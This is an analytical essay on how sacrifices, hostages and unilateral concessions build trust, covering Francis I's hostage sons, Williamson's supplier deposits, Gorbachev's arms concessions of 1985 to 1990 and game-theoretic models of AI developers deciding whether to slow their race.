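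I think requiring a sacrifice can help a group build trust by sorting newcomers, but only if free riders dislike the sacrifice more than useful members do. It works better if it also makes free riding less attractive afterwards. The commune records are consistent with this but don't prove it.

### What makes a good hostage

Honest people have to pay for gifts and sacrifices along with everyone else. A hostage is something valuable that one party places in another's power and loses if it cheats. An honest party gets the hostage back, so in the example with endless new victims it could keep its whole 100, rather than the 44 it had left after buying the gift.

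A hostage can also keep people honest when no gift could. Cheating brings in 60 instead of 10, an immediate gain of 50. If a party is certain to lose something it values at more than 50 whenever it cheats, it does better to be honest, however impatient it is.

But the holder may be dishonest too. If the holder could sell the hostage for 200, it would have a reason to accuse the giver of cheating and keep the hostage. A good hostage is therefore valuable to the giver but worth little to the holder. It also helps if an independent party decides whether the giver has broken the agreement, or if each side holds a hostage from the other.

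For centuries rulers gave their children as hostages to guarantee treaties. In February 1525 the army of the emperor Charles V captured King Francis I of France at the battle of Pavia. Under the Treaty of Madrid, signed in January 1526, Francis promised to give up Burgundy. Charles let him go home to arrange this on condition that his two eldest sons took his place as prisoners. The two sides made the exchange that March on the river Bidasoa, at the Spanish border. The dauphin was eight, and his brother Henri was almost seven.

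Before signing, Francis had secretly declared that a promise made in captivity would not bind him. Once back in France, he kept Burgundy, and in May he joined an alliance against Charles. The boys spent more than four years in Spain, where their captors treated them increasingly harshly. Under the Treaty of Cambrai of 1529, Charles settled for a ransom of two million gold écus, and the boys came home in July 1530.

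Francis certainly loved his sons, but apparently not enough to give up Burgundy for them. He also had little reason to think that Charles would kill them, since their deaths would have brought Charles neither Burgundy nor a ransom and would have disgraced him among other Christian rulers. Francis realistically risked a long separation and a large ransom. The deterrent value of a hostage depends on what the holder is likely to do, which may be much less severe than the worst the giver fears.

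Dynastic marriages gave two ruling families a more comfortable stake in each other's welfare. A princess at a foreign court was partly a hostage for her family's good behaviour, and her children might inherit an interest in both countries. The Madrid treaty also included such a marriage. Francis married Charles's sister Eleanor in 1530, but the two men were at war again by 1536. Francis and Eleanor had no children, so there was no heir whom both families wanted to protect.

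### Hostages in business

The economist Oliver Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) applies the idea mainly to a supplier who must build equipment that is useful to only one buyer. Suppose the equipment costs 100, making the parts costs another 40, and the agreed price is 140, but the buyer may cancel. If business turns bad and the parts are worth only 90 to the buyer, it will cancel rather than pay 140, and the supplier will lose its 100. Cancelling is wasteful because the equipment already exists and the supplier could make parts worth 90 for 40. A supplier who expects the buyer to cancel when business is bad will not build the equipment.

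Now suppose the buyer deposits 100, which it loses if it cancels. Taking the parts costs 140 and cancelling costs 100, so the buyer will take the parts whenever they are worth more to it than the difference of 40, which is exactly when they are worth making. The supplier can build the equipment, and a buyer who does not cancel gets the deposit back.

If the buyer cancels and the supplier receives the deposit, the supplier recovers the cost of its equipment. But if the cost of making the parts rises from 40 to 60, delivering them earns the supplier only 80 towards its equipment, while a cancelled order brings in 100. The supplier then has a reason to deliver late or argue over details until the buyer gives up. A deposit worth only 30 to the supplier removes this temptation, but it also removes most of the supplier's protection against an honest cancellation, so the supplier will ask for a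 higher price. The ideal hostage, worth a lot to the giver and nothing to the holder, therefore prevents cheating but leaves the victim uncompensated when something goes wrong. Williamson gives the example of a king who loves his two daughters equally. The king does better to send the plainer one as a hostage, because the captor will be less tempted to keep her.

Businesses can reduce the danger by depending on each other. Williamson discusses oil companies that supplied each other's customers in different regions. If one company cut off supplies, the other could do the same, so neither needed to hand over a deposit. In franchise agreements, the dependence often runs in one direction. A restaurant owner who has paid for fittings that suit only one chain will lose much of their value if the chain ends the agreement, so she has a reason to keep the kitchen clean. The chain could threaten to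 end the agreement unfairly, but the owner is protected because other people will be less willing to buy a franchise if they hear about it.

### Whether trust can be bought

Kenneth Arrow objected in *The Limits of Organization* (1974) that anyone who has to buy trust already doubts what they have bought. He is right about paying someone simply to believe you. Suppose a stranger offers you 30 to lend him 100 for a week. An honest borrower who expects to make 20 from the loan would never offer that much. A thief would, because he keeps the 100 and ends up with 70, so the offer should make you trust him less.

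A gift or a hostage is different because it changes something other than the giver's popularity. It must still meet the separating condition from the first section, which is that an honest party would make the sacrifice and a cheat would not. Generosity alone may fail this test. In a model by Blumberg, people cannot show that they are kind by refusing payment for what they do, because a selfish person gains more than a kind one from a reputation for kindness and would refuse payment too.

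Williamson himself strongly objected to calling any of this trust. In *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* (1993), he argued that "calculative trust" is a contradiction in terms. Williamson thought Coleman's banker took a reasonable business risk when he guaranteed £200,000 for the Norwegian shipowner, and that calling it trust only made the decision harder to understand. Williamson wanted to keep the word for relations between family, friends and lovers, where people do not watch each other for signs of cheating.

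His argument applies well to hostages, which provide assurance but, like strict controls, reveal little about how a party would behave without them. The gift custom in Carmichael and Macleod's model also makes cheating unprofitable without revealing who would like to cheat.

Aimone and colleagues' experiment is harder to fit into Williamson's scheme, because nobody could punish a player who made a large sacrifice to join a group and then kept all the tokens. Keeping them was still the most profitable choice, so the other members were relying on people who could gain by letting them down. Giving up some of their own earnings had bought these members better grounds for trust, if not trust itself, by matching them with partners who were more likely, though not certain, to cooperate.

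Payment can reveal reasons to trust someone or, as with a deposit, create reasons to rely on them. It may also spoil relationships that people value because nobody is keeping accounts. The Saturday Evening Post's *Notes From Scrooge* (2013) objects that signalling love is not the same as expressing it. If a gift only showed how much the giver loved somebody, it argues, cash would do as well, and a larger sum would mean greater love. Economists can reply that cash attracts people who want the money, but that does not address the rest of the objection. A husband who asks his wife for a deposit against infidelity may get a very reliable promise, but he also shows her that he doesn't trust her.

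## Gorbachev's concessions, 1985 to 1990: how a military rival came to be trusted

In 1985 the Soviet Union and the United States each had to judge what the other would do once it had the chance. Neither was going to send its leader's children to live in the other's capital as a guarantee, as Francis I had done. The Soviet army kept thousands of tanks in Eastern Europe. A Soviet general could say they were there to stop the next invasion from the west, while a NATO general saw an army that could overrun West Germany. Nobody could tell who was right by counting the tanks, because the same tanks could be used to defend or attack. President Reagan's planned missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, worried Moscow for a similar reason. It would protect American cities, but also make it safer for the United States to attack first.

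A state that arms for its own safety makes its rivals less safe, so they arm too, and two states that only want to be left alone can end up in an arms race. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Between 1985 and 1990, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev tried to escape it by making concessions, often before the Americans had offered anything in return.

### Osgood's small steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed something similar a generation earlier. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he told a disarmament meeting that every hostile move in the Cold War drew a matching move and made each side look more like a monster to the other. Osgood found the matching encouraging because if the two sides copied each other so readily when they armed, they might also do so when they disarmed.

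Charles Osgood's 1962 book called the method GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction. Under his rules, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a government should announce each step in advance as part of a deliberate policy and invite the other side to respond. It should keep taking steps for a considerable time even without a response, and take bigger risks only as the other side reciprocates.

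In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Within five days the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, and a treaty banning atmospheric tests followed that summer. By autumn the exchange of gestures had begun to stall. Osgood's influence on these events is unclear. Matthew Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), writes that Kennedy knew Osgood's book, but Kennedy's national security adviser said he had not heard of GRIT until many years later.

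Bunn explains that each step had to be small and reversible enough to be safe, but large enough to convince the adversary that something had really changed. These requirements conflict because an aggressor can also take a small, reversible step without giving up much.

### How large a concession has to be

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out when a concession can meet both requirements. In his model, reassurance is possible if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. There are two types of state. A security seeker has stag hunt preferences, so it would rather cooperate with a peaceful rival than exploit it. An aggressor has prisoner's dilemma preferences, so it would rather exploit the rival. Each state knows its own type but has only a belief about the other's.

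Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out the model with these payoffs:

| What happens | Payoff to a security seeker | Payoff to an aggressor |
|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | 2 | 1 |
| It arms, the rival shows restraint | 1 | 2 |
| It shows restraint, the rival arms | −1 | −1 |
| Both arm | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each state thinks there is a one-third chance that the other is a security seeker. If they meet only once, a security seeker expects a payoff of 0 from restraint (a third of 2, minus two-thirds of 1) and 0.33 from arming, so it arms. One-third is below the trust threshold, which is one-half with these payoffs.

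Now suppose that the states can show restraint on something else before they reach the main issue, and that each side would take restraint in this first stage as proof of peaceful intentions and arming as proof of the opposite. If the first stage matters as much as the second, a security seeker that shows restraint has a one-in-three chance of getting 2 now and 2 later, and otherwise loses 1. It expects 0.67 from restraint, compared with 0.33 from arming. An aggressor could feign restraint, get 1 now, and exploit a trusting rival for 2 later, but it would expect only 0.33 because its rival might arm at once. It expects 0.67 from arming immediately. The two types therefore behave differently, so each side learns the other's type.

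Changing the size of the first stage can spoil the result:

| Size of first stage (main issue = 1) | Security seeker: restraint / arming | Aggressor: feigned restraint / arming | Who shows restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 / 0.13 | 0.53 / 0.27 | Both types, so it proves nothing |
| 1 | 0.67 / 0.33 | 0.33 / 0.67 | Only the security seeker |
| 3 | 0.67 / 1.00 | −0.33 / 2.00 | Neither |

If t is the initial chance that the rival is a security seeker, and t is below one-half, the first stage separates the types when its size s satisfies

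2t < s < 2t/(1 − 2t)

At t = 1/3, s must be between 0.67 and 2. Kydd concluded that a suitable size always exists, however suspicious the two states are, and the formula gives the same result. But at t = 0.1, s must be between 0.20 and 0.25, so very suspicious rivals need a first concession that is small and almost exactly the right size.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them students, who played for about a dollar a round. When the stakes were higher, restraint in the first stage was better evidence that a player was peaceful. Security seekers sent fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. As Kydd expected, pairs of security seekers were most likely to end up cooperating when the first stage had moderate stakes. But they cooperated much less often than the model predicts, and low initial trust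 made cooperation harder to reach. The players also knew the exact odds of meeting an aggressor, which governments never do.

### The test moratorium of 1985

On 29 July 1985, less than five months after taking office, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons. The halt was to run from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, until at least 1 January, and he invited the United States to join, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Await U.S. Reply on A-Tests* (1985). This closely fit Osgood's idea of a good first step, because Gorbachev announced the halt publicly, invited a response, and later extended it to January 1987 although the Americans had kept testing.

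Reagan's officials dismissed the Soviet halt to nuclear testing as propaganda. The Soviet Union gave up little at first. *The Nuclear Test Resolution*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained that the halt began only after the Soviets had finished their tests for 1985. Moscow could also resume testing whenever it liked. A White House statement that December (Reagan Library, 1985) said that the Soviets had broken an earlier moratorium with some 40 explosions in a few weeks.

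Outsiders could not visit the Soviet test sites. On the day of the announcement, the White House invited Soviet experts to bring their own instruments to Nevada and measure an American test. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan on 5 December that American inspectors would be welcome if the United States joined the halt in testing, and Time reported that the administration then began to listen. The offer of inspectors apparently did more to persuade officials than four months without a Soviet test.

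The moratorium won over some of the Western public, and the Soviet Union sacrificed more the longer it lasted. In August 1986 FBIS (1986), the American government's service for monitoring foreign broadcasts, noticed that Gorbachev was taking unusual trouble to justify the extension at home, where he might be under pressure to resume testing. But it thought he was mainly addressing Reagan's Western critics. The State Department rejected the halt again. In Kydd's terms, the first stage was too small, because an aggressor could also have paused its tests, waited for the Americans to do the same, and resumed when it suited. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

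### Missiles and inspectors

In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had to eliminate 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* summary on Atomic Archive. Gorbachev agreed to give up more than twice as many missiles as Reagan, including the SS-20s that had most alarmed Western Europe. This concession was harder to reverse than a pause in testing.

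The treaty was still a fairly safe concession, because a security seeker could give up the shorter-range missiles without leaving itself defenceless. The London Review of Books' *Will the INF Treaty do any good?* pointed out that the Americans kept some 13,800 long-range warheads and the Soviets more than 10,000.

American inspectors could now check what the Soviets did. In the first three years, 129 American teams inspected the destruction of missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Each country also stationed up to 30 inspectors outside a factory in the other, the Soviets at Magna in Utah and the Americans at Votkinsk in the Urals. Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 and was still making the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile that looked very similar from outside. The National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections* explains that the Americans had particularly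 insisted on permanent monitors. Without them, the Soviets could have passed off a banned missile as a permitted one.

Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016) argue in *Trust or verification?* that admitting inspectors is itself an act of trust, because a state that accepts inspection also accepts that it is vulnerable. Their argument is persuasive for the decision to sign, since Moscow had refused such visits for decades and an inspector might learn more than the treaty required. Once the inspectors were at the gates, however, the Americans relied mostly on assurance rather than trust, and another year without a banned missile at Votkinsk revealed little about whether the Soviets wanted to cheat.

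*Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021), a study of how American officials read Soviet signals, dates Reagan's change of mind about Gorbachev to 1987 and later. At the Moscow summit in 1988, Reagan took back his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire". The rest of his government changed its view less. An American intelligence estimate of December 1988 found that the basic elements of Soviet defence policy had not changed, and critics of the treaty complained that it left the Soviet advantage in tanks and troops untouched.

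### Leaving Afghanistan

The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan in 1979, and Gorbachev promised to have his troops out by 15 February 1989. This meant accepting defeat and leaving an allied government to fight on alone. The retreat was large enough to confirm without special inspectors, and the last troops left on time.

Yet a state losing a war has a reason to withdraw even if it hopes to win the next one. In December 1988 Michael Armacost, a senior American diplomat, told Pakistan's ambassador that he expected the Soviets to keep their promise to withdraw. He also dismissed Gorbachev's other proposals for Afghanistan as neither new nor serious, and thought that Soviet approaches to one resistance leader "reflected Soviet desperation". He believed the promise because he could see why Moscow wanted to leave, and nothing in the record of the conversation (National Security Archive, 2018)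 suggests that the withdrawal had changed his view of Soviet aims.

### Half a million soldiers

At the United Nations on 7 December 1988, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops, a tenth of the total, within two years, without waiting for NATO to make cuts of its own. The cuts in Europe included 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft, and six tank divisions were to leave Eastern Europe by 1991. According to Bowen, this went 20 per cent beyond the most that Western negotiators had demanded.

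Gorbachev was giving up the Soviet Union's main military advantage in Europe and taking a personal risk. He persuaded the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner cabinet, to accept unilateral cuts without telling it the numbers. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev warned him to find housing for the officers who would lose their posts. Gorbachev never fully did so, and the National Security Archive partly blames this for the military's growing opposition up to the attempted coup of August 1991.

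The CIA had not expected such a cut. Douglas MacEachin, who ran its Soviet analysis, told a Senate committee while Gorbachev was speaking that if his office had predicted a week earlier that the Soviets would cut 500,000 troops, "we would have been told we were crazy". In an estimate two weeks before the speech, US intelligence agencies had judged that the Soviets would prefer to trade reductions with NATO, and that any apparent unilateral cut would really be a reorganisation to make their army fight better.

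American officials could check this promise without a treaty, though they had to wait. In October 1989 the National Intelligence Council (1989) reported that the withdrawals were real and about half complete, and that they would significantly reduce what Soviet forces in Eastern Europe could do in battle. It also found that the Soviets had not been entirely frank. They were enlarging artillery battalions from 18 guns to 24 in the divisions that stayed, and might bring in another 2,000 armoured troop carriers.

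The new American president, George H. W. Bush, was slow to respond. When he met Gorbachev in New York just after the speech, he said he would need a little time to review the issues. In January 1989 his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said Gorbachev was using a peace offensive to make trouble in the Western alliance. Bush said in May that the Soviets would have to earn a new relationship, because they had promised one before and gone back on it. In a September directive, he called for changes to the Soviet military that Moscow could reverse only "at great cost, economically and politically", a standard that fits Kydd's theory of how states build trust.

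Bowen distinguishes between understanding a signal and changing one's mind because of it. By his account, Bush and Scowcroft understood that Gorbachev meant to reassure them and was taking a political risk to do so, but they still did not conclude that Soviet aims had changed. Eisenhower's officials had reacted similarly in 1960, when Khrushchev announced a large cut in troops. They saw that he was relying on nuclear missiles instead, so he could discharge the soldiers without making his country much less dangerous. The cuts of 1988 were harder to dismiss for that reason, because Gorbachev had already agreed to destroy the missiles best suited to a war in Europe.

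### The empire let go

In the same speech, Gorbachev said that every country had a right to choose its own system, with no exceptions. Soviet leaders had sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 to prevent such a choice. In 1989 the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell one after another, the Berlin Wall opened in November, and the Soviet troops stationed nearby stayed in their barracks.

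Giving up Eastern Europe was Gorbachev's largest concession and the easiest to verify. The Soviet Union lost the ring of allied states it had held since the Second World War, and anyone with a television could see that he was not using force to keep them. An aggressor might give up some tanks to make NATO relax, but it is hard to see why it would give up the territory from which it would have attacked.

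Bush began to reassess Soviet intentions when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989, three weeks after the Wall opened. Their conversations reassured him that the Soviets were unlikely to use force to stop German reunification. In 1990 the two German states united, and the new Germany stayed in NATO with Soviet consent.

### Weakness, friendship and slow learning

The Soviet economy was failing, and Gorbachev could not reform it while paying for an arms race. On 3 November 1988 he told the Politburo that the country spent more than twice as much as the United States on its military, and that publishing the figures would ruin his foreign policy. If he could no longer afford the soldiers, discharging them was partly a way to save money. Some American analysts argued in 1989 that the Soviets only wanted breathing space and might return to their old habits once the economy recovered.

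Weakness probably explains why Gorbachev wanted to spend less, but it explains less well why he gave up so much more than the Americans did or admitted foreign inspectors to a missile factory. An aggressor short of money could have cut forces far from Europe and kept its best tank divisions in place. Bowen cites the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who argues that the economic pressure was not strong enough to force unilateral cuts. The evidence is less clear for the end of 1989, when Gorbachev badly needed Western aid and had little power to resist events in Eastern Europe. His restraint then was partly a choice and partly a result of these limits.

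Americans often credit Reagan's military build-up with forcing the concessions. Wittner notes in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that Gorbachev, Chernyaev and the diplomat Anatoly Dobrynin all denied that it had intimidated them. Their denials are weak evidence, since they would probably have denied it even if it were true.

Personal meetings seem to have mattered to Reagan, who met Gorbachev at four full summits and came to like him. But meetings cannot have been enough on their own. Bush had been Reagan's vice-president throughout and met Gorbachev in New York in 1988, yet he began his presidency suspicious of Gorbachev and worried that Reagan had fallen for his charm. A meeting at Malta a year later helped change Bush's mind. By then the Berlin Wall was open and half the troops and equipment Gorbachev had promised to withdraw were gone, so Bush had much more reason to believe him. The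 record doesn't show how much of the change came from the conversation and how much from the earlier events.

The National Security Archive blames the Bush team for wasting a year in which both sides could have made deep cuts in nuclear weapons. The Archive had Soviet records that Scowcroft could not see. He also had a better reason to hesitate than prejudice, because Gorbachev might not stay in power. If the White House was 90 per cent sure of Gorbachev's sincerity but only 60 per cent sure that he would stay in power, and expected any successor to be hostile, the chance of lasting Soviet restraint was only 54 per cent. According to Bowen, Bush's advisers worried that the more Gorbachev gave up to prove his sincerity, the more likely his own generals were to remove him, as some of them tried to do in August 1991.

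Still, waiting had drawbacks. Gorbachev had hoped to use agreements with the West to strengthen his position at home, and by the time of the Malta summit he was losing his ability to deliver further concessions. By holding back because he might lose power, the Bush administration may have made that outcome slightly more likely.

Officials may also have doubted Gorbachev less than they said. While he was in New York, Italy's defence minister complained to an American envoy that parliaments were becoming "infected with the sense of diminished threat" and would not pay for defence. A government that wants to keep its military budget has a reason to sound more suspicious than it is. In the autumn of 1991 Bush ordered many short-range nuclear weapons withdrawn without a treaty, and Gorbachev immediately did the same. That exchange is better evidence of trust than speeches are, though after the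 coup Bush also had reason to worry about who would control the Soviet weapons.

The order of the steps makes it impossible to say how much each contributed. Western beliefs changed most after the largest concessions, as Kydd's model implies, but those also came last and might have looked like tricks without the earlier steps. The moratorium persuaded few officials by itself, but it led to the first offer of inspectors. With only one case, nobody can check what the same concessions would have achieved from a leader whom Reagan disliked, or from a country with a healthy economy.

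### After the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, leaving Russia with most of its weapons and its obligations under the INF Treaty. By then the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, and inspections continued for another ten years. In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

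Gorbachev kept the promise he made in 1987, so this does not show that Americans were wrong to trust him. But his sacrifices were evidence about him and his government, and gave Americans little evidence about a Russian president who took office years later. Inspections continued after Gorbachev left office, but the treaty limited how long they could last. The monitors left Votkinsk in 2001, and when the new missile appeared, neither side had a right under the treaty to inspect it.

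## What trust between AI developers would be worth

Gorbachev could disband half a million soldiers and still have a large army and thousands of nuclear weapons. A leading AI company has less to fall back on if it slows down and its rivals do not. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take these remarks to mean that each firm would like to slow down, but only if the others do.

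A developer that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that a careful developer has to pay for testing and research, and must be willing to delay or abandon a system that turns out to be unsafe. Meanwhile, a faster company can win customers who will find it hard to switch, and can secure scarce chips and researchers. When one company cuts its safety work to go faster, the others fall behind and have a reason to cut theirs.

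Drug companies also race to market without abandoning safety, probably because regulators, courts and customers make unsafe drugs costly to sell. Askell and colleagues argue that these pressures are weaker in AI, because buyers can rarely judge how safe a system is and much of the harm could fall on people who never bought it. Developers would have less reason to cut corners if being first brought little advantage. Latecomers can learn from a pioneer's mistakes and often do better, so Askell and colleagues present their argument as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases.

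### Which game the developers are playing

If winning the race is very valuable and not very dangerous, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which trust is useless unless they expect to deal with each other again.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this is the wrong game for describing a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. People who favour such a race assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. But a rival that expected to be at the winner's mercy might attack first. A system able to defeat a great power's army would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it, and if they kept control, they could use it against their own country's democracy. Both states would therefore rather hold back together than race. The paper calls this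 a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still make cooperation possible, but one of their examples suggests a stricter standard. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it builds. By the same arithmetic, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. A state needs less trust in its rival if it thinks it is more likely to lose control of its own technology. If the United States put that chance at 40 per cent, it would hold back if it were more than 60 per cent sure that China would too.

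Katja Grace doubts that the AI race is worth winning. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares it to several cities each hauling a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies can do the same, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The fact that everyone is hurrying does not prove that hurrying is in anyone's interest. If the horse is probably full of soldiers, a city should leave it outside whatever its neighbours do. The city therefore needs a better look at the horse, and trusting its neighbours would add nothing.

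These three views need not contradict one another, because the game depends on how dangerous the technology is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at its own steady pace. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium (a set of strategies that neither firm would want to change alone) is to race, and when it is high, the only equilibrium is to keep pace with safety research. In between, both are equilibria, and which one the firms reach can depend on what each expects the other to do.

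The paper's formulas also show when the two firms would be better off slowing down together. Suppose each firm's profits grow by 25 per cent a year if both race and by 15 per cent if both slow to the pace of safety research. Slowing down lowers growth by 10 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if racing carries a steady risk of disaster above 10 per cent a year. But this joint calculation leaves out each firm's incentive to race alone and take business from its rival.

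Two developers may also disagree about the danger. A cautious one may see an assurance game, while a bolder one sees a prisoner's dilemma and intends to race whatever the other promises. The cautious developer would be wrong to trust the bolder one, and a sincere exchange of views would only confirm this. Evidence about the risk might help more, since it could persuade the bolder developer that it is also in an assurance game, where trust is useful.

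### How trust feeds on itself

Askell and colleagues express the decision with four payoffs. A developer gets *a* if both sides cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it races while the other cooperates, and *d* if both race. If *p* is its probability that the other will cooperate, it should cooperate when

pa + (1−p)b > pc + (1−p)d

When *a* is more than *c* and *d* is more than *b*, as in an assurance game, rearranging gives a trust threshold of

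(d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b))

The paper draws five factors from this condition. Cooperation becomes more likely when developers have more confidence in each other, gain more from cooperating together, lose less from cooperating alone, gain less from exploiting a cooperative rival, and both expect a worse result from racing. The last four factors change how much confidence a developer needs to cooperate, and the first determines whether it has enough.

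The factors also affect one another. Suppose that developer A will hold back only if it is at least 60 per cent sure that developer B will too, and it is only 50 per cent sure. If B knows this, it expects A to race, so it races too and confirms A's doubts. If A then sees something that raises its confidence to 70 per cent, B has less reason to race, but only if B knows that A's confidence has risen and can therefore expect A to hold back. A loss of confidence can likewise give both developers more reason to race, which is why Askell and colleagues see some value in forgiving an occasional lapse that may have been a mistake.

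They recommend correcting false beliefs about the risks and about rivals' intentions, working together on shared research problems, opening more development to oversight, and rewarding companies that keep to safety standards. They also compare two attempts at self-regulation in other industries. The American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants and has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose penalties. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no such backing, and scholars generally consider it less successful. The comparison suggests that developers may find it easier to trust each other when a third party can punish cheating.

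### A worked estimate

These figures are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. A developer gains $20 billion if it and its only rival both hold back, and loses $30 billion if it holds back alone. Racing on counts as zero, whatever the rival does. The threshold formula gives 30/50, so the developer should hold back only if it is more than 60 per cent sure that its rival will too.

At a belief of 0.5, it expects 10 − 15 = −$5 billion from restraint, so it races and gets zero. At 0.8, it expects 16 − 6 = $10 billion. The rise in belief is therefore worth up to $10 billion, provided the new belief is correct.

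This result is very sensitive to the inputs.

| Change to the example | Trust threshold | Value of a rise in belief from 0.5 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | $10 billion |
| Restraint alone costs $60 billion | 0.75 | $4 billion |
| Restraint alone costs $90 billion | 0.82 | Nothing |
| Mutual restraint gains only $10 billion | 0.75 | $2 billion |
| Racing against a restrained rival gains $10 billion | 0.75 | $2 billion |
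| Racing against a restrained rival gains $25 billion | None | Nothing |

The example becomes a prisoner's dilemma in the bottom row. In the row above, the developer expects $10 billion from restraint at a belief of 0.8 but would expect $8 billion from racing, so trust adds only $2 billion. A finance director deciding how much to spend on trust would therefore learn more from studying the temptation to race than from refining the estimate of the gain from mutual restraint.

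Fear of the race itself lowers the threshold. If both developers expect to lose $10 billion when they race each other, and nothing else changes, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Trying restraint first on a project with a tenth of the stakes also helps. The threshold stays at 0.6, but a mistake costs only $3 billion.

If a developer trusts a rival that does not trust it back, the rival will race and the developer will lose $30 billion. The developer may therefore gain more by being trusted than by trusting. If it is certain that only a lack of trust keeps its rival from cooperating, it could spend almost $20 billion on winning that trust and still come out ahead. Askell and colleagues likewise conclude, without giving figures, that companies should be willing to spend up to what cooperation would earn them on credible demonstrations that they intend to cooperate.

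### When openness backfires

Developers who know more about each other do not always trust each other more or behave more safely. In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, a model in which teams can have different amounts of information about their own and their rivals' capabilities. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that the chance of disaster in the model depends on how safely the winner has worked, and that each team has a level of enmity towards the others. At an enmity of 0.4, a team thinks a rival's victory is 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. Askell and colleagues report that, in the model, a leader takes more risks when a competitor is close behind.

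A simplified example shows how information can then do harm. Thorough safety work takes ten weeks, and each week skipped adds five percentage points to the chance of disaster. A developer values winning safely at 100, a rival's safe victory at 60, and a disaster at 0. One developer leads by 20 weeks in nine races out of ten and by two weeks in the other.

If neither developer knows who is ahead or by how much, both can do the full ten weeks of safety work. A developer that skipped three weeks would win only one more race in 20, and would add a 15 per cent risk of disaster to every race it was going to win anyway. If both learn that the gap is two weeks, the one behind can win by skipping three weeks, which raises its payoff from 60 to 85. The leader then has to skip some too, and they undercut each other until the leader is doing only two weeks of safety work and the risk of disaster is 40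 per cent.

Information about capabilities can also make developers safer. If each developer had wrongly believed the other was close behind, a leader that learned it was 20 weeks ahead could take the full ten weeks. The effect of openness about capabilities therefore depends on how close the race is and on what the developers believed before. A 2024 paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues studies a related question, how uncertainty about unequal capabilities affects spending on safety.

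*Racing to Ruin* examines a different kind of openness, whether a firm can see that its rival has stopped. In its model, two firms advance until each decides to stop for good. The risk of disaster comes from advancing the technology, not from using it, so it disappears once both have stopped. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race always ends by a predictable point, where advancing further isn't worth the risk even if the rival stood still. Either firm can stop there, knowing the other will see it and stop too.

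Fudenberg and Koh then also assume that news of a stop arrives late and that each firm thinks its rival may be a reckless type that will never stop. The race can now end in two ways. Both firms can stop on a common date, or one can stop first and hope that the other notices and follows.

Faster news makes it safer to stop first, because a sensible rival will follow sooner. But it also reduces what a firm loses by ignoring the common date and racing until its rival's stop is confirmed. If sensible firms would rather wait for confirmation, the common date fails. The table shows how sure a firm must be that its rival is not reckless, based on the paper's formulas and illustrative values, with its unit of time treated as a year.

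| Average delay in the news | To stop on a common date | To stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7.5% | 24% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 3 months | 29% | 6% |

Two firms that are each 8 per cent sure of the other can stop on a common date if the delay is three years. If better monitoring cuts the delay to one year, they can no longer stop on a common date and neither can stop first, so they race until disaster strikes. If it cuts the delay to three months, one of them can stop first.

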